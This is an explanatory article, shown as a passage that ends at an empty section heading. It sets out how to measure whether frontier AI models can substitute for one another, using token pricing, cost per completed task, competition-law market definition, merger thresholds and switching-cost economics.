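# Measuring how substitutable frontier AI models are for one another

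## What it means for one AI model to replace another

The substitutability of AI models is the degree to which users can replace one with another. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given date, because few companies build them and many firms run products on them. Economists study substitutability through prices and sales. Engineers give two models the same work and compare the results, while regulators of essential services want to know how long switching would take. These approaches can produce different results for the same pair of models.

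A hypothetical online furniture retailer runs its customer-service software on a single frontier model. The model is closed, so the retailer can use it only through its developer or a cloud provider the developer has licensed, whereas anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The software sends each customer's message to the model through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests and receive answers. The retailer pays by the token, which is a word or part of a word that the model processes, and its bill for a million conversations a month is about $30,000. The developer then announces a 10% price rise, which would add about $3,000 a month, and the retailer has to decide whether to switch to another model.

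A 10% rise is small by recent standards. On 1 December 2026, the price of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon doubled from $2 to $4 per million input tokens and from $10 to $20 per million output tokens when a promotional discount ended, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. OpenAI, by contrast, cut the price of one of its models by 80%, and less than two weeks later, in August 2026, Anthropic scrapped a planned price rise for Claude Sonnet 5, according to The Stack's *Anthropic follows OpenAI with frontier model price cuts*.

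### Three questions in one decision

Functional substitutability is whether another model does the job as well. The retailer can test this by giving a rival model a thousand old conversations and comparing the replies. Economic substitutability is whether buyers actually switch when price or quality changes. Operational substitutability is whether a user can switch soon enough when access to a model ends.

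Suppose the rival resolves just as many queries in the test, at the price the retailer used to pay. The two models are then functional substitutes for this job. But to switch, the retailer would have to rewrite the instructions its software gives the model, repeat the safety and quality checks, and retrain the staff who supervise it, at a cost of perhaps $60,000. Economists call this a switching cost because the buyer pays it only when changing supplier. Switching would save $3,000 a month, so it would take twenty months to pay for itself. Both models will probably have successors by then, so the retailer stays with its current one. If most customers are in the same position, the models are poor economic substitutes at this price difference, even if their answers are very similar.

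Now suppose the developer withdraws the model on two weeks' notice, and the checks take ten weeks. The retailer will have to switch, but it will spend eight weeks without working software. Another firm that uses the same model only to sort incoming email by topic might switch in an afternoon.

The answers can also differ in the opposite direction. The retailer might keep a small open-weight model on its own servers that can tell customers where their parcel is and pass everything else to a human. That model does the job worse, and nobody would choose it over the frontier model at anything near current prices, but it can serve as an operational substitute for a few weeks.

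### Where in the chain a buyer chooses

Several companies may stand between the one that trained a model and the person who reads its answer. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, describe the trade in API access as a vertical supply chain in which some firms occupy more than one position. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are at the top. Below them, inference providers run models on their own computers and sell access. The large clouds (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud) serve certain closed models under special agreements, while specialists such as Together AI and Groq mostly serve open-weight ones. Routers, of which OpenRouter is the leading example, give access to many models through one interface. The makers of applications, like the retailer's software, come next, followed by the end users.

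Different people can choose the model at almost any of these points. A firm that buys directly from a developer chooses when it signs up and writes its code. A firm that buys through a cloud chooses from that cloud's catalogue and may never consider a model outside it. A router's customer can choose with each request. OpenRouter, for example, lets customers name fallback models to use under set conditions. The retailer's shoppers don't choose the model and probably don't know which one answers them. A person who subscribes to a chatbot picks the application and its developer together.

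The buyer of an open-weight model also chooses a host. Any firm with enough suitable processors can offer such a model, and Demirer and colleagues counted 14 that at least ten providers offered in late 2025, while most closed models had a single provider. The hosts run the same model but differ in price, speed and reliability. A buyer can therefore change either the provider or the model and keep the other, so anyone reporting a statistic on "switching" needs to specify which changed. A model with many hosts does not necessarily have many buyers. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, a 2026 measurement study of hosted open-weight models, attributes demand partly to migration cost and to the testing that customers have already done on a model.

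Access can also fail at any link. The software developer Simon Willison relied on GitHub Models, a service that offered many developers' models through one interface. He learned that GitHub had retired it when an automated job stopped working (Willison, 2026, *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”*). The job would have failed even if every model behind the service had remained on sale elsewhere.

### Elasticity, diversion and differentiation

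One standard measure of how buyers respond to price is own-price elasticity, the percentage change in a product's sales when its own price rises by 1%. Suppose the developer of the retailer's model sells 1,000 units a month across all its customers, and sales fall to 850 after the 10% price rise. That is a 15% fall for a 10% rise, so the elasticity is −1.5.

Diversion ratios measure where the 150 lost units went, which that figure does not. Suppose 60 went to rival B, 45 to rival C and 15 to an older model from the same developer, and customers stopped buying the other 30. The diversion ratio from the retailer's model to B is the share of the lost sales that B gained, 60 out of 150, or 40%. For C it is 30%. The Department of Justice's *Evaluating Competition Among Firms*, part of the US merger guidelines, uses this ratio to measure how closely two firms compete. The higher it is, the more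 a merger between them would weaken the restraint on prices. The share that goes to rival products as a group, here 70% for B and C together, is called the aggregate diversion ratio or recapture rate.

The cross-price elasticity is the percentage change in one product's sales when another product's price rises by 1%. If a 10% price rise brings B 60 new sales on top of 600, B's sales grow by 10% and its cross-price elasticity is 1. If the same rise brings C 45 new sales on top of 3,000, C's sales grow by 1.5% and its elasticity is 0.15. C gained three quarters as many sales as B, but its elasticity is less than a sixth of B's because C was larger to begin with. The diversion ratio is therefore usually easier to interpret when judging which products compete with each other.

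Some buyers use two or more suppliers in the same period, which economists call multihoming. A firm that does this may be substituting between models, giving both the same kind of work and shifting the balance as prices change. Or it may send complaints to one model and parcel queries to another because each is better at its part. The two models are then closer to complements, and a price rise on one might move very little work to the other.

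AI models differ in more than one way. Vertical differentiation covers differences that all buyers rank alike, such as accuracy, since everyone prefers the more accurate model at equal prices. Horizontal differentiation covers differences that buyers rank according to their tastes or tasks, such as style or skill at one kind of work. *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), by the testing company Artificial Analysis, reports that Sonnet 5 scored just ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, a larger model from the same developer, on two tests of professional office work, but behind it on tests heavy in reasoning and knowledge. A single overall score hides this difference because it ranks both models on one vertical scale.

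### Why the price per token misleads

All the ratios above require a price and a quantity. The most obvious measures, the posted price per million tokens and the number of tokens sold, are both poor.

Each developer's software splits text into tokens in its own way, and the method may change between versions, so a token is not a fixed unit. Willison (2026), in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, estimated that Claude Opus 4.7 costs about 1.4 times as much as Opus 4.6 after accounting for the newer model's different way of splitting text. A single model can also have several prices. Google charges from $2 to $7.20 per million input tokens for Gemini 4 Argon, depending on the service level, and at the standard level it charges 10% more for requests outside its global service.

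The cost of using a model also depends on how much text it generates. Many models write long hidden reasoning before they reply, and developers generally bill it as output, which costs more per token than input. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, ran eight models on nine sets of tasks and compared each pair's posted prices with the actual bills. In 55 of 252 comparisons, the model with the lower posted price cost more. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, reports that a revised version of the study, with 336 comparisons, found such reversals in roughly one in three. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a posted price 78% below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 but cost 22% more to run. On one lottery problem that both models solved, GPT-5.2 used about 500 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used over 11,000. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the bills without reasoning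 tokens, 70% of the reversals disappeared, which is good evidence that reasoning tokens caused most of them. Some of the rest may arise because the study measured posted price as the sum of the input and output prices, which doesn't match any particular buyer's mix of tokens.

Buyers can also set a model's effort level. Willison asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and the drawing cost about 12, 18 and 89 cents at three effort settings of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

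Caching has the opposite effect. When software repeatedly sends the same long instructions, the provider can store them and charge far less to read them back. Google's current list price for stored input is a twentieth of its normal input price. In one set of coding runs in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), stored input made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the spending, while output made up less than 4% of the tokens but more than half of the spending.

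Finally, the buyer also pays for failed attempts. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) combines the cost of an attempt and the success rate into one number. If an attempt costs C on average and succeeds with probability R, a buyer who keeps trying needs 1/R attempts on average, so a success costs C/R. A model that succeeds half the time at 2 cents an attempt costs 4 cents per success, and one that never succeeds has an infinite cost. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that the buyer can recognise a failure at no cost. Neither assumption is safe in customer service. For example, a model that fails on a query once will often fail on it again.

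The practical measure is cost per completed task, which is total spending on a batch of work, including failed attempts, divided by the number of tasks done to an acceptable standard. Moon's study calculates cost this way, including wrong answers and calls that produced no answer in the total. The "cost per task" in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* instead divides by all tasks, solved or not, which makes a cheap model that often fails look more economical than it is.

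The retailer can now compare its present model with a second rival at less than half the token price:

| | Present model, after the rise | Cheaper rival |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens, input / output | $4.40 / $22 | $2 / $10 |
| Tokens per conversation, input / output | 5,000 / 500 | 5,000 / 2,000 |
| Cost of one attempt | 3.3 cents | 3.0 cents |
| Share of queries resolved | 80% | 60% |
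| Cost per completed task | 4.1 cents | 5.0 cents |
| Cost per query if a human takes each failure at $4 | 83 cents | $1.63 |

The rival's token price is 55% lower, but its cost per completed task is about a fifth higher. The last row matters more. When people handle the queries the model fails to resolve, raising the share it resolves by one percentage point is worth 4 cents a conversation, which is more than the entire token bill. The price rise that made the buyer consider switching is worth 0.3 cents. Such a buyer will hardly react to token prices but may react strongly to quality.

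Quantities measured in tokens have the same problem. If customers switch to a model that uses twice as many tokens for the same work, 60 units lost to the rival appear as 120 units gained, and a calculation that ignores this can produce a diversion ratio above 100%. A customer who responds to the price rise by lowering the effort setting also reduces token sales, but without switching models.

### Who uses the numbers

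Competition authorities usually have to decide which products belong to a market before they can rule on a merger or determine whether a firm has enough market power to warrant action against its conduct. They often ask whether a single owner of all the products could profitably raise the price. The European Commission's notice on market definition includes products that customers regard as interchangeable given their characteristics, prices and intended use. It also considers how well a product integrates with others and how reliable its supply is. One product can substitute for another without the reverse being true. In one Austrian telecoms merger, the Commission found that fixed internet access was a limited substitute for mobile data. In another, which started from internet access at home, it put fixed and mobile in the same market. Similarly, a frontier model may replace a small model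 for sorting email even though the small model could not replace it on harder tasks.

Supervisors of critical services, such as banking or electricity regulators, decide how far a firm may depend on one supplier and what fallback it must have ready. They want services to keep running, so the supply chain matters to them as much as the models do. Two models from different developers can go down together if they run on the same cloud. Running one model on three clouds protects a firm against the failure of any one cloud, but not against the developer withdrawing the model.

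Deployers, the firms that build models into their products and work, decide which model to buy, whether to pay to keep a second one tested and ready, and what to ask for in the contract. The retailer gets two weeks' notice but takes ten weeks to change models, so it needs to either do most of the checks on a second model in advance or negotiate eight more weeks' notice.

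## The tests competition authorities use to define a market

An AI market could be defined narrowly enough to include only two rival frontier models, or broadly enough to include every model on sale plus the older software and the people who do the same work. Competition authorities usually decide which products belong in a market with the hypothetical monopolist test, which the US Department of Justice introduced in its 1982 merger guidelines. The analyst imagines that one firm owns a group of products and works out whether it could profitably raise prices by a small, lasting amount, usually 5%. If it could, the group is a market, because products outside it do little to hold its prices down.

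### Building up from one model

The developer in the furniture retailer's example sold 1,000 units a month and lost 150 of them when it raised its price by 10%. If each unit originally sold for $30 and cost $10 to supply, the developer earned $20 on each of 1,000 units, or $20,000 a month. After the increase, it earned $23 on each of 850 units, or $19,550. The increase cut its profit by $450 a month, so the model is not a market by itself.

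The analyst then adds the closest rival, B, which gained 60 of the lost sales, more than any other product. If one firm owned both models and also earned $20 on each unit of B, those 60 units would bring in $1,200 and turn the $450 loss into a $750 gain, so the two models together pass the test. US agencies require a profitable price rise on only one product in the group, but raising both prices would also be profitable here. If B lost 15% of its 600 units and 40% of the lost units moved to the first model, joint profit would grow from $32,000 to $33,488 a month.

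Rival C is outside this market even though it sells three times as many units as the first model. More than one group of models can pass the test and count as a market. The first model and C would also pass, since C gained 45 of the 150 lost units, and so would all three models together. US agencies accept that markets can overlap, and they can choose the one that fits the merger they are reviewing.

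### Critical loss

The same calculation works without dollar figures. Let X be the price rise and M the margin, which is the price minus the cost of supplying one more unit, both as shares of the original price. If L is the share of sales lost, the firm earned M per unit on all its sales before the rise and earns M + X on the remaining 1 − L. It breaks even when

M = (M + X)(1 − L), which gives L = X / (X + M).

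The critical loss is the share of sales a firm can lose before a price rise stops being profitable. With a 5% rise and a 60% margin, it is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.60), or 7.7%. For the retailer's developer, with a 10% rise and a margin of two thirds, it is 13%. The developer lost 15%, so the rise was unprofitable.

The margin is harder to determine for AI than for most software. Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta (2026), in *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition*, note that a web browser costs almost nothing to supply to one more user, while an AI product consumes computing power and electricity with every use. How much of that cost varies with sales depends on the developer's contracts. A developer that rents processors by the hour saves the rent when sales fall, while one that has committed to years of capacity saves very little. The same firm could therefore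 have a margin of 60% or 90%, depending on which costs are treated as variable, and its critical loss would be 7.7% or 5.3% respectively. Training costs don't affect the margin, because they don't change with the number of tokens sold.

### Why high margins favour narrow markets

Merging firms often used critical loss to argue for broad markets. They said that high margins make the critical loss small, and that surely more than 7.7% of customers would leave after a price rise, so the market must include more rivals. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro replied in 2003 that a high margin is also evidence that fewer customers would leave. If customers were very sensitive to price, a firm with a 60% margin could earn more by cutting its price, and it would already have done so.

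For a firm that sells one product and maximises its profit, the margin equals 1 divided by the size of the own-price elasticity. A 60% margin therefore implies an elasticity of about −1.67, so the firm would lose 8.3% of its sales after a 5% price rise. That is slightly above the critical loss of 7.7%, so recapturing a few of the lost sales would make the price rise profitable.

Suppose the other products in the group recapture a share D of the sales that any one of them loses. If all prices in the group rise together, each product's loss shrinks from X/M to (X/M)(1 − D). This is below the critical loss, X / (X + M), whenever D is greater than X / (X + M). Katz and Shapiro thus showed that a group is a market if its recapture rate, or aggregate diversion ratio, exceeds the critical loss.

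| Margin | Sales one product loses after a 5% rise | Critical loss, and so the recapture needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| 30% | 16.7% | 14.3% |
| 60% | 8.3% | 7.7% |
| 85% | 5.9% | 5.6% |

The top row might describe a company that hosts an open-weight model. Suppose ten hosts sell the same model, each with a 15% margin, and a host that raises its price loses customers equally to the other nine. One rival recaptures 11% of the lost sales and two recapture 22%, which is still too little, so the analyst has to add a third to reach 33%. An authority would then normally include all ten hosts, because the remaining six are equally close substitutes. At a 60% margin, one rival that recaptures 8% is enough, so two closed frontier models can easily form a market.

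The result assumes that the products have similar prices, margins and diversion ratios, that sales fall linearly as price rises, and that each firm sets its own price to maximise its current profit. AI developers may well break the last assumption by pricing low to win users. Demand is then less sensitive to price than the margin implies, and the market is narrower than the formula suggests. If developers coordinated their prices, it would be broader. Switching costs can also make the fall in sales non-linear, because a customer who ignores a 5% rise might rewrite its software to switch after a 30% one.

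A narrow market isn't evidence of excessive profit, because a developer needs a margin over its running costs to recover what it spent on training.

### How analysts measure diversion

The recapture rule needs a diversion ratio, and analysts have four main ways to get one. The most direct is to ask customers what they would have bought if their first choice had been unavailable. Compiani, Morozov and Seiler (2025), in *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data*, turned this question into an experiment. Participants chose one of ten books, listed in random order at random prices. The experimenters then removed the chosen book and asked participants to choose from the remaining nine.

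Second choices measure something slightly different from what the test requires. Removing a product forces every customer to move, including the loyal ones, while a 5% price rise moves only those who were close to leaving. The two groups may prefer different rivals. Survey respondents can also name a rival without having to switch to it. Second-choice data therefore probably describe how customers respond to a model's withdrawal better than how they respond to a price rise.

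Win-loss records are sales teams' notes on which rival won each contract. They suit large AI contracts, which buyers and developers negotiate, but they depend on what the customer told the salesperson. Switching data show which customers cut their spending on one model and raised it on another, but those customers may have switched for reasons other than price. If thousands of customers leave in the week a rival releases a better model, the data show who gained from the release, whereas a price rise might have sent customers somewhere else.

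The fourth method is to estimate a demand model from prices and sales. The simplest version, the plain logit, assumes that lost customers go to rivals in proportion to the rivals' sales. In the retailer's example, C sells 3,000 units and B sells 600, so a plain logit would predict that C gains five times as many of the lost customers as B, but B in fact gained more. Richer models let customers differ in which product features they value. Compiani and colleagues estimated one such model from book reviews, using only first choices, and checked it against the second choices. It improved on a model with ordinary product attributes by about as much as that model improved on the plain logit.

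Their method needs only purchase data and either text or images, which makes it attractive for AI models, whose important attributes are hard to list. But the researchers warn against using it when the change under study also alters the product, and AI developers often revise their models.

### Pricing pressure in mergers

An authority can also use diversion ratios to assess a merger without first defining a market, a method Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro set out in 2010. A developer that raises its price loses what it earned from the customers who leave. If it merges with a rival, it recovers some of that loss from customers who switch to the rival, which gives it more incentive to raise its price. The upward-pricing-pressure index measures this added incentive.

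Suppose the retailer's developer buys rival B, which also sells at $30 a unit with a $20 margin. For each unit the developer loses by raising its price, B gains 0.4 units and earns $8. Dividing that $8 by the developer's own $30 price gives 27%, the gross upward pricing pressure index (GUPPI). If the developer bought C instead, the gain would be 0.3 × $20, or $6, and the index would be 20%. In general, the GUPPI is the diversion ratio times the rival's percentage margin times the ratio of the rival's price to the firm's own.

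Farrell and Shapiro then subtract an allowance for cost savings. With a saving of 10% of the $10 running cost, the pressure from buying B falls from $8 to $7. Firms facing straight-line demand pass on about half of this pressure, so the price might rise by $3.50, or 12%, before B's price also adjusts.

A related measure is how far running costs would have to fall for a merger to leave prices unchanged. If 40% of the sales each model lost went to the other, the merged firm would need a margin of $33 on a $30 product to have no reason to raise prices, which is impossible even if computing were free. High margins make pricing-pressure figures large for almost any two close AI rivals.

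The consultancy Oxera's *European Commission Draft Merger Guidelines under EUMR 139/2004* (2026) criticised the Commission for referring to these indices without explaining how they relate to one another or when each is useful. Oxera also pointed out that the framework suits markets where firms post prices, and that negotiated prices and limited capacity need different analysis. In AI, consumers and small firms pay list prices, large firms negotiate, and a developer short of processors may be unable to serve the customers its rival loses. A diversion ratio measured when that developer had spare capacity would overstate how much it could gain during a shortage.

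### The guidelines and thresholds in late 2026

Authorities combine these tools with measures of concentration, chiefly the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares. Five developers with shares of 35%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 10% give an HHI of 2,450. If the largest buys one of the smallest, the index rises by 2 × 35 × 10, or 700.

The current US merger guidelines date from 2023. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, told staff in February 2025 that they remained in force, and Oxera still cited them as the US model in June 2026. Their hypothetical monopolist test uses a price rise, usually of 5%, "or other worsening of terms". The agencies also accept other evidence of a market, such as direct competition between the merging firms and the way the industry groups products. They presume harm at a lower level of concentration than under the 2010 guidelines,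 which set the threshold at an HHI of 2,500 and a rise of 200. Guidelines do not bind the courts, and Citeline's *More Pharma Mergers Will Be Presumed Anticompetitive Under New FTC/DOJ Guidelines* warned, when the draft was published, that the agencies might have trouble winning cases.

The EU has separate texts for market definition and merger assessment. The Commission's 2024 notice on market definition covers both merger and antitrust cases (IEU Monitoring, 2024). Irish Legal News' *European Commission adopts revised Market Definition Notice* describes the notice's long review of the kinds of evidence and their weight. The Commission uses a price rise of 5 to 10% as a reference point but does not have to apply the test numerically. It can rely on product characteristics, past switching, customers' views and internal documents.

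According to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026), the European Commission adopted new merger guidelines in December 2026 to replace those of 2004 and 2008. They apply to mergers that firms notify from 1 January 2027, and the legal test is still whether a merger would significantly impede effective competition, as Business Quarter's *Europe overhauls its corporate merger guidelines* (2026) notes. The thresholds for the new regime in the table below come from the April 2026 draft, as described in Reed Smith's *Competitiveness, resilience and sustainability at forefront of EU's draft merger guidelines*, and the Commission may have changed them before adoption.

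The UK Competition and Markets Authority's Merger Assessment Guidelines (March 2021) describe the hypothetical monopolist test but treat market definition as a starting point. When the evidence on closeness of competition is good, the authority avoids fine judgements about products near the market's boundary.

| Guidelines | Concentration thresholds |
|---|---|
| US, 2023 | Agencies presume harm if HHI exceeds 1,800 and rises by more than 100, or if the merged share exceeds 30% and HHI rises by more than 100 |
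| EU, 2004, for competitors that notify before 2027 | Concerns unlikely if the merged share is below 25%, if HHI is below 1,000, if it is 1,000 to 2,000 and rises by less than 250, or if it is above 2,000 and rises by less than 150 |
| EU, April 2026 draft, for all merger types | The same, except that above 2,000 the merged share must be below 50% and the rise below 150 |
| UK, 2021 | No HHI thresholds |

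A merger that crosses the US threshold is presumed harmful, and the firms must rebut that presumption. Falling below the EU threshold is some indication that a merger won't harm competition, but exceeding it creates no presumption of harm.

These numbers all depend on how the market is defined. In the five-developer example, the merger raises the HHI to 3,150 and is presumptively harmful in the US. If the analyst doubles the size of the market by adding hundreds of tiny sellers of open-weight models, every developer's share halves, the pre-merger HHI falls to about 613, and the merger adds only 175, which would raise no concern under any of the guidelines. The Commission's draft acknowledges the limits of market shares. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, it called them "useful first indicators" and planned to consider margins, price sensitivity, and a firm's research and products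 in development as well. A company with no sales could therefore count as an important competitor.

### Where AI strains the test

*Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Manne, Auer and colleagues, 2024), a submission to the Justice Department from a research centre critical of early intervention in AI, argues that AI may not be a suitable unit for defining a market because it covers many distinct products, some of which compete with products that use no AI. The hypothetical monopolist test can handle this, because the analyst adds the next closest substitute to the candidate market whatever technology it uses. For the furniture retailer, a human costs $4 a query and the model about 3 cents, so competition from human staff would not prevent a 5% rise in the model's price. For a firm that translates routine documents, older translation software might be a closer substitute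 than a second frontier model.

Chan and colleagues point out that consumers often use several AI products and can switch easily, while firms that have built a model into their work may face lasting switching costs. If sellers can charge the two groups different prices, an authority can define a separate market for each.

Many people pay nothing for a chatbot, so a test based on a 5% price rise does not work for them. Authorities can instead ask whether a monopolist could profitably make the product slightly worse. The Commission used this reasoning against Google over its Android phone software in 2018, and the EU's General Court accepted it in 2022 without requiring an exact measure of how much worse. China's Supreme People's Court took a similar approach to free messaging software in 2014.

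The same profit calculation applies to a drop in quality if the drop saves money. Suppose a developer with a 60% margin starts answering with a smaller model, which cuts its cost per unit by 5% of the price. Its margin rises to 65%, and the critical loss is again 7.7%.

The difficulty is choosing the size of the drop in quality. For the retailer, each percentage point of queries that the model resolves is worth 4 cents a conversation, and an attempt costs 3.3 cents. A 5% price rise costs it less than 0.2 cents, equivalent to a fall of about 0.04 points in the share of queries resolved, which no practical test would detect. A 5% fall in quality, from 80% resolved to 76%, costs it 16 cents, nearly five times its whole token bill. An analyst who treats the two changes as equivalent will find that the retailer is indifferent to the price rise but switches when quality falls, and will define two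 different markets for the same buyer. Stating each quality change as its equivalent in money for a particular type of buyer avoids this, though the answer then differs between buyers. Without that conversion, the quality test is better as a qualitative guide.

If models improve every few months while prices stay the same, a hypothetical monopolist could harm buyers just by improving its models more slowly. The test can account for this by comparing the monopolist's price with the price buyers would have paid under competition. Suppose competition would have cut the price of a completed task from 10 cents to 6 cents over a year. A 5% rise then means a price of 6.3 cents, which leaves buyers worse off than under competition even though they pay far less than before. The weakness is that someone has to forecast the 6 cents, and even a small error in the forecast can exceed the 5% rise being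 tested.

**Usage limits.** If a developer keeps a subscription at $20 a month but cuts the number of messages it includes from 1,000 to 800, the price per message rises 25%, from 2 cents to 2.5 cents, for a customer who used all 1,000. A customer who sends 100 messages is unaffected. Developers can also raise prices without changing the listed price by changing how their software splits text into tokens. The US agencies' phrase about worsening terms covers such changes, but the analyst needs data on how many customers reach the limit, because average revenue per subscriber would not change.

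A host can load a different open-weight model onto its processors in hours, so a price rise on one model may attract new sellers almost at once. Competition authorities account for this at different stages. The European Commission can widen the market when most suppliers could switch production in the short term at little extra cost. US agencies define the market by how customers would respond to a price rise, then count firms that could enter rapidly as participants and assign them market shares.

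The assumed speed of entry has to be realistic for the product. Hosts can switch between existing models quickly, but a developer without a frontier model needs months of training and a lot of money to make one. Manne and colleagues cite the economist Susan Athey's suggestion that two or three good enough open models might be sufficient to constrain the closed ones. That would be true only for tasks on which the open models are good enough, which is a question of functional substitutability.

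**The cellophane fallacy.** In 1956 the US Supreme Court found that du Pont did not have a monopoly in cellophane. Du Pont made about three quarters of the cellophane sold in the US, but customers readily switched to other wrapping materials, and cellophane was less than a fifth of that wider market. Economists later pointed out that a monopolist raises its price until any further rise would drive away too many customers, and at that price even poor substitutes look close. The $450 that the retailer's developer lost by raising its price would look the same whether strong rivals held its price down or it had no real rivals and was already charging the monopoly price.

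In merger cases, the analyst can generally start from current prices, because the authority wants to know whether the merger would raise them. In a case about a dominant firm's conduct, the analyst should start from a competitive price instead. That price is hard to estimate for AI. The prices of hosts competing to sell the same open-weight model give some idea of running costs plus an ordinary return, but they leave out most of the cost of training.

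AI prices may also be too low. If a company uses profits from its other businesses to sell AI cheaply, its customers may hardly react to a 5% rise because the product is still a bargain. The test then defines the market too narrowly. A test of Google's Gemini 4 models in November 2026, before their discount ended, would have started from half the price that buyers faced a month later. The price after the discount ended is a better starting point, provided that customers have had time to respond to it.

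## How economists measure the cost of switching supplier

The furniture retailer would have to spend about $60,000 to change models. A price test on customers like it therefore measures their switching costs as much as the quality of the alternatives.

Farrell and Klemperer's (2006) survey of the theory, *Coordination and Lock-In*, traces switching costs to any investment in the current seller that the buyer would have to repeat with a new one. A buyer incurs learning costs once per supplier, so a firm that has learned to use two suppliers can move between them without relearning either. Transactional costs, such as closing one account and opening another, recur with every move. Contract penalties, by contrast, only transfer money from buyer to seller, so a regulator that bans them saves buyers money without creating work for anyone.

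### Low prices first, high prices later

The basic model, which Paul Klemperer set out in 1987, has two periods and sellers with identical products. Suppose two developers could each serve the retailer at a cost of $120,000 a year. In the second year, the developer that already has the contract can charge just under $180,000, because its rival would sell at cost but the retailer would have to pay another $60,000 to switch. Both developers know in the first year that winning the contract will be worth $60,000 in the second, so competition pushes the first-year price down by that amount, to $60,000.

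If supply costs c₁ in the first year and c₂ in the second, and the switching cost is s, the price is c₁ − s in the first year and c₂ + s in the second. The retailer pays $240,000 in total, which equals the cost of serving it, so the switching cost has not made the retailer worse off.

An investigator who saw only one year's price would misread it. The first year's price is half of cost and could look like an attempt to drive out the rival. The second year's price is three times as high and could look like monopoly pricing. Google's doubling of its Gemini 4 prices when a promotional discount ended fits this pattern, but it doesn't prove that customers were locked in, because sellers also run discounts to get people to try a product.

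A low introductory price may not fully compensate buyers for the high price they pay later. As Farrell and Klemperer point out, a very low introductory price can attract people who leave as soon as it ends, so sellers may spend the money on marketing instead of discounts. Buyers who can vary their usage will use too much in the cheap period and too little in the expensive one. A seller can also exploit its existing customers by lowering quality, which is harder to specify in a contract than price.

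### When switching costs raise average prices

A developer that charges everyone the same list price has to choose between a low price that wins new customers and a high price that earns more from existing ones. Beggs and Klemperer (1992), in *Multi-Period Competition with Switching Costs*, modelled two firms in a market where new customers arrive every period and some old ones leave. Prices and profits in the model were higher than they would be without switching costs. But customers in the model never switched after their first purchase, which amounts to an infinite switching cost.

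*Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2006) simulates markets in which customers can leave their supplier. As the switching cost increased, the average price first fell and then rose. In one case it was still below its starting level when the buyer had a 77% chance of staying with the same product. Firms cut prices to win customers because each one was worth more in later periods. When the simulated firms ignored the future, prices rose with switching costs at every level.

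They then estimated switching costs of 15 to 60% of the purchase price from household purchases of orange juice and margarine. Costs of that size, and even costs several times larger, lowered prices in the simulations. Cabral (2008), in *Small Switching Costs Lead to Lower Prices*, argued that this result is fairly general when switching costs are low. *Re-examining the effects of switching costs* reaches a similar conclusion for the long run at almost any level of switching cost, unless customers are much more patient than firms.

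The effect of switching costs on prices depends on how concentrated the market is. In Fabra and Garcia's *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs*, higher switching costs slow the fall in prices while one firm is much larger than its rival, and they raise current prices if the gap is wide enough. Fabra and Garcia conclude that switching costs are a concern only in concentrated markets. Frontier AI may well be one.

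There is also direct evidence that switching costs can keep prices up. In *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, Viard studied toll-free phone numbers in the US after customers gained the right to keep their number when they changed phone company. AT&T and MCI cut their prices, and cut them most on large contracts, where customers were probably more locked in.

A firm that has built a model into its software is more like those phone customers than like someone buying juice. But the retailer's $60,000 switching cost is 200% of its monthly bill and only 17% of its yearly bill, so whether it counts as small depends on how often the retailer reconsiders its supplier.

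### Why customers stay

Suppose 90 of a developer's 100 customers renew every year. They may prefer its model, find moving too expensive, or not have thought about switching. These reasons have different implications for substitutability, but all three are consistent with the same renewal rate.

| Reason for staying | Does a rival do the job as well? | Response to a 5% price rise | If the model disappears |
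|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting preference | No, for this customer | Small, if the preference is strong | Lasting loss of quality |
| Switching cost | Perhaps | None until the gap exceeds the cost of moving | One large bill, then little loss |
| Inattention | Perhaps | None until something prompts a decision | Little loss beyond the inconvenience |

Data on the same buyers over time can help to separate these explanations. Suppose a rival halves its price for three months and then restores it. Customers who simply prefer the original model will try the rival and then go back. If many of them stay, the purchase itself has changed what they do next, which economists call state dependence. In *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010) found state dependence in grocery purchases even after controlling flexibly for differences in taste. Farrell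 and Klemperer describe a similar finding for large organisations. The economist Shane Greenstein found that US federal agencies in the 1970s tended to buy mainframe computers from their existing vendor, even after he controlled for other reasons the agency and vendor might suit each other.

Switching costs are easy to mismeasure. Farrell and Klemperer also mention Shum's estimate that households changing their brand of breakfast cereal bear an average switching cost of $3.43, more than the price of any brand. An estimate that large probably includes some of the households' preference for their usual brand. In *Unobserved Heterogeneity, State Dependence, and Health Plan Choices*, Pakes, Porter and colleagues allowed each person a separate, fixed preference for each health plan and studied who switched when the plans changed. They found much smaller switching costs than standard methods gave.

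In a simplified case, a buyer chooses plan A when it is $10 cheaper than plan B, so it can't prefer B by more than $10. Later, A costs $40 more than B and the buyer switches to B. If its tastes haven't changed, its switching cost is at most $50, however much it likes A. A buyer who stays is less informative, because either a strong preference for A or a high switching cost could explain the choice.

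Records that start late can also bias estimates. A dataset that begins in January may show that a customer uses model A, but not why it chose A the year before. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues report in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* that mishandling this earlier history can bias the measured effect by a factor of 2 to 2.5. In *Nonparametric Estimation of Demand with Switching Costs*, Kong, Dubé and Daljord (2024) estimate upper and lower bounds on brand loyalty instead of a single number, which seems a sensible way to report results for AI models too.

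### Shy's shortcut

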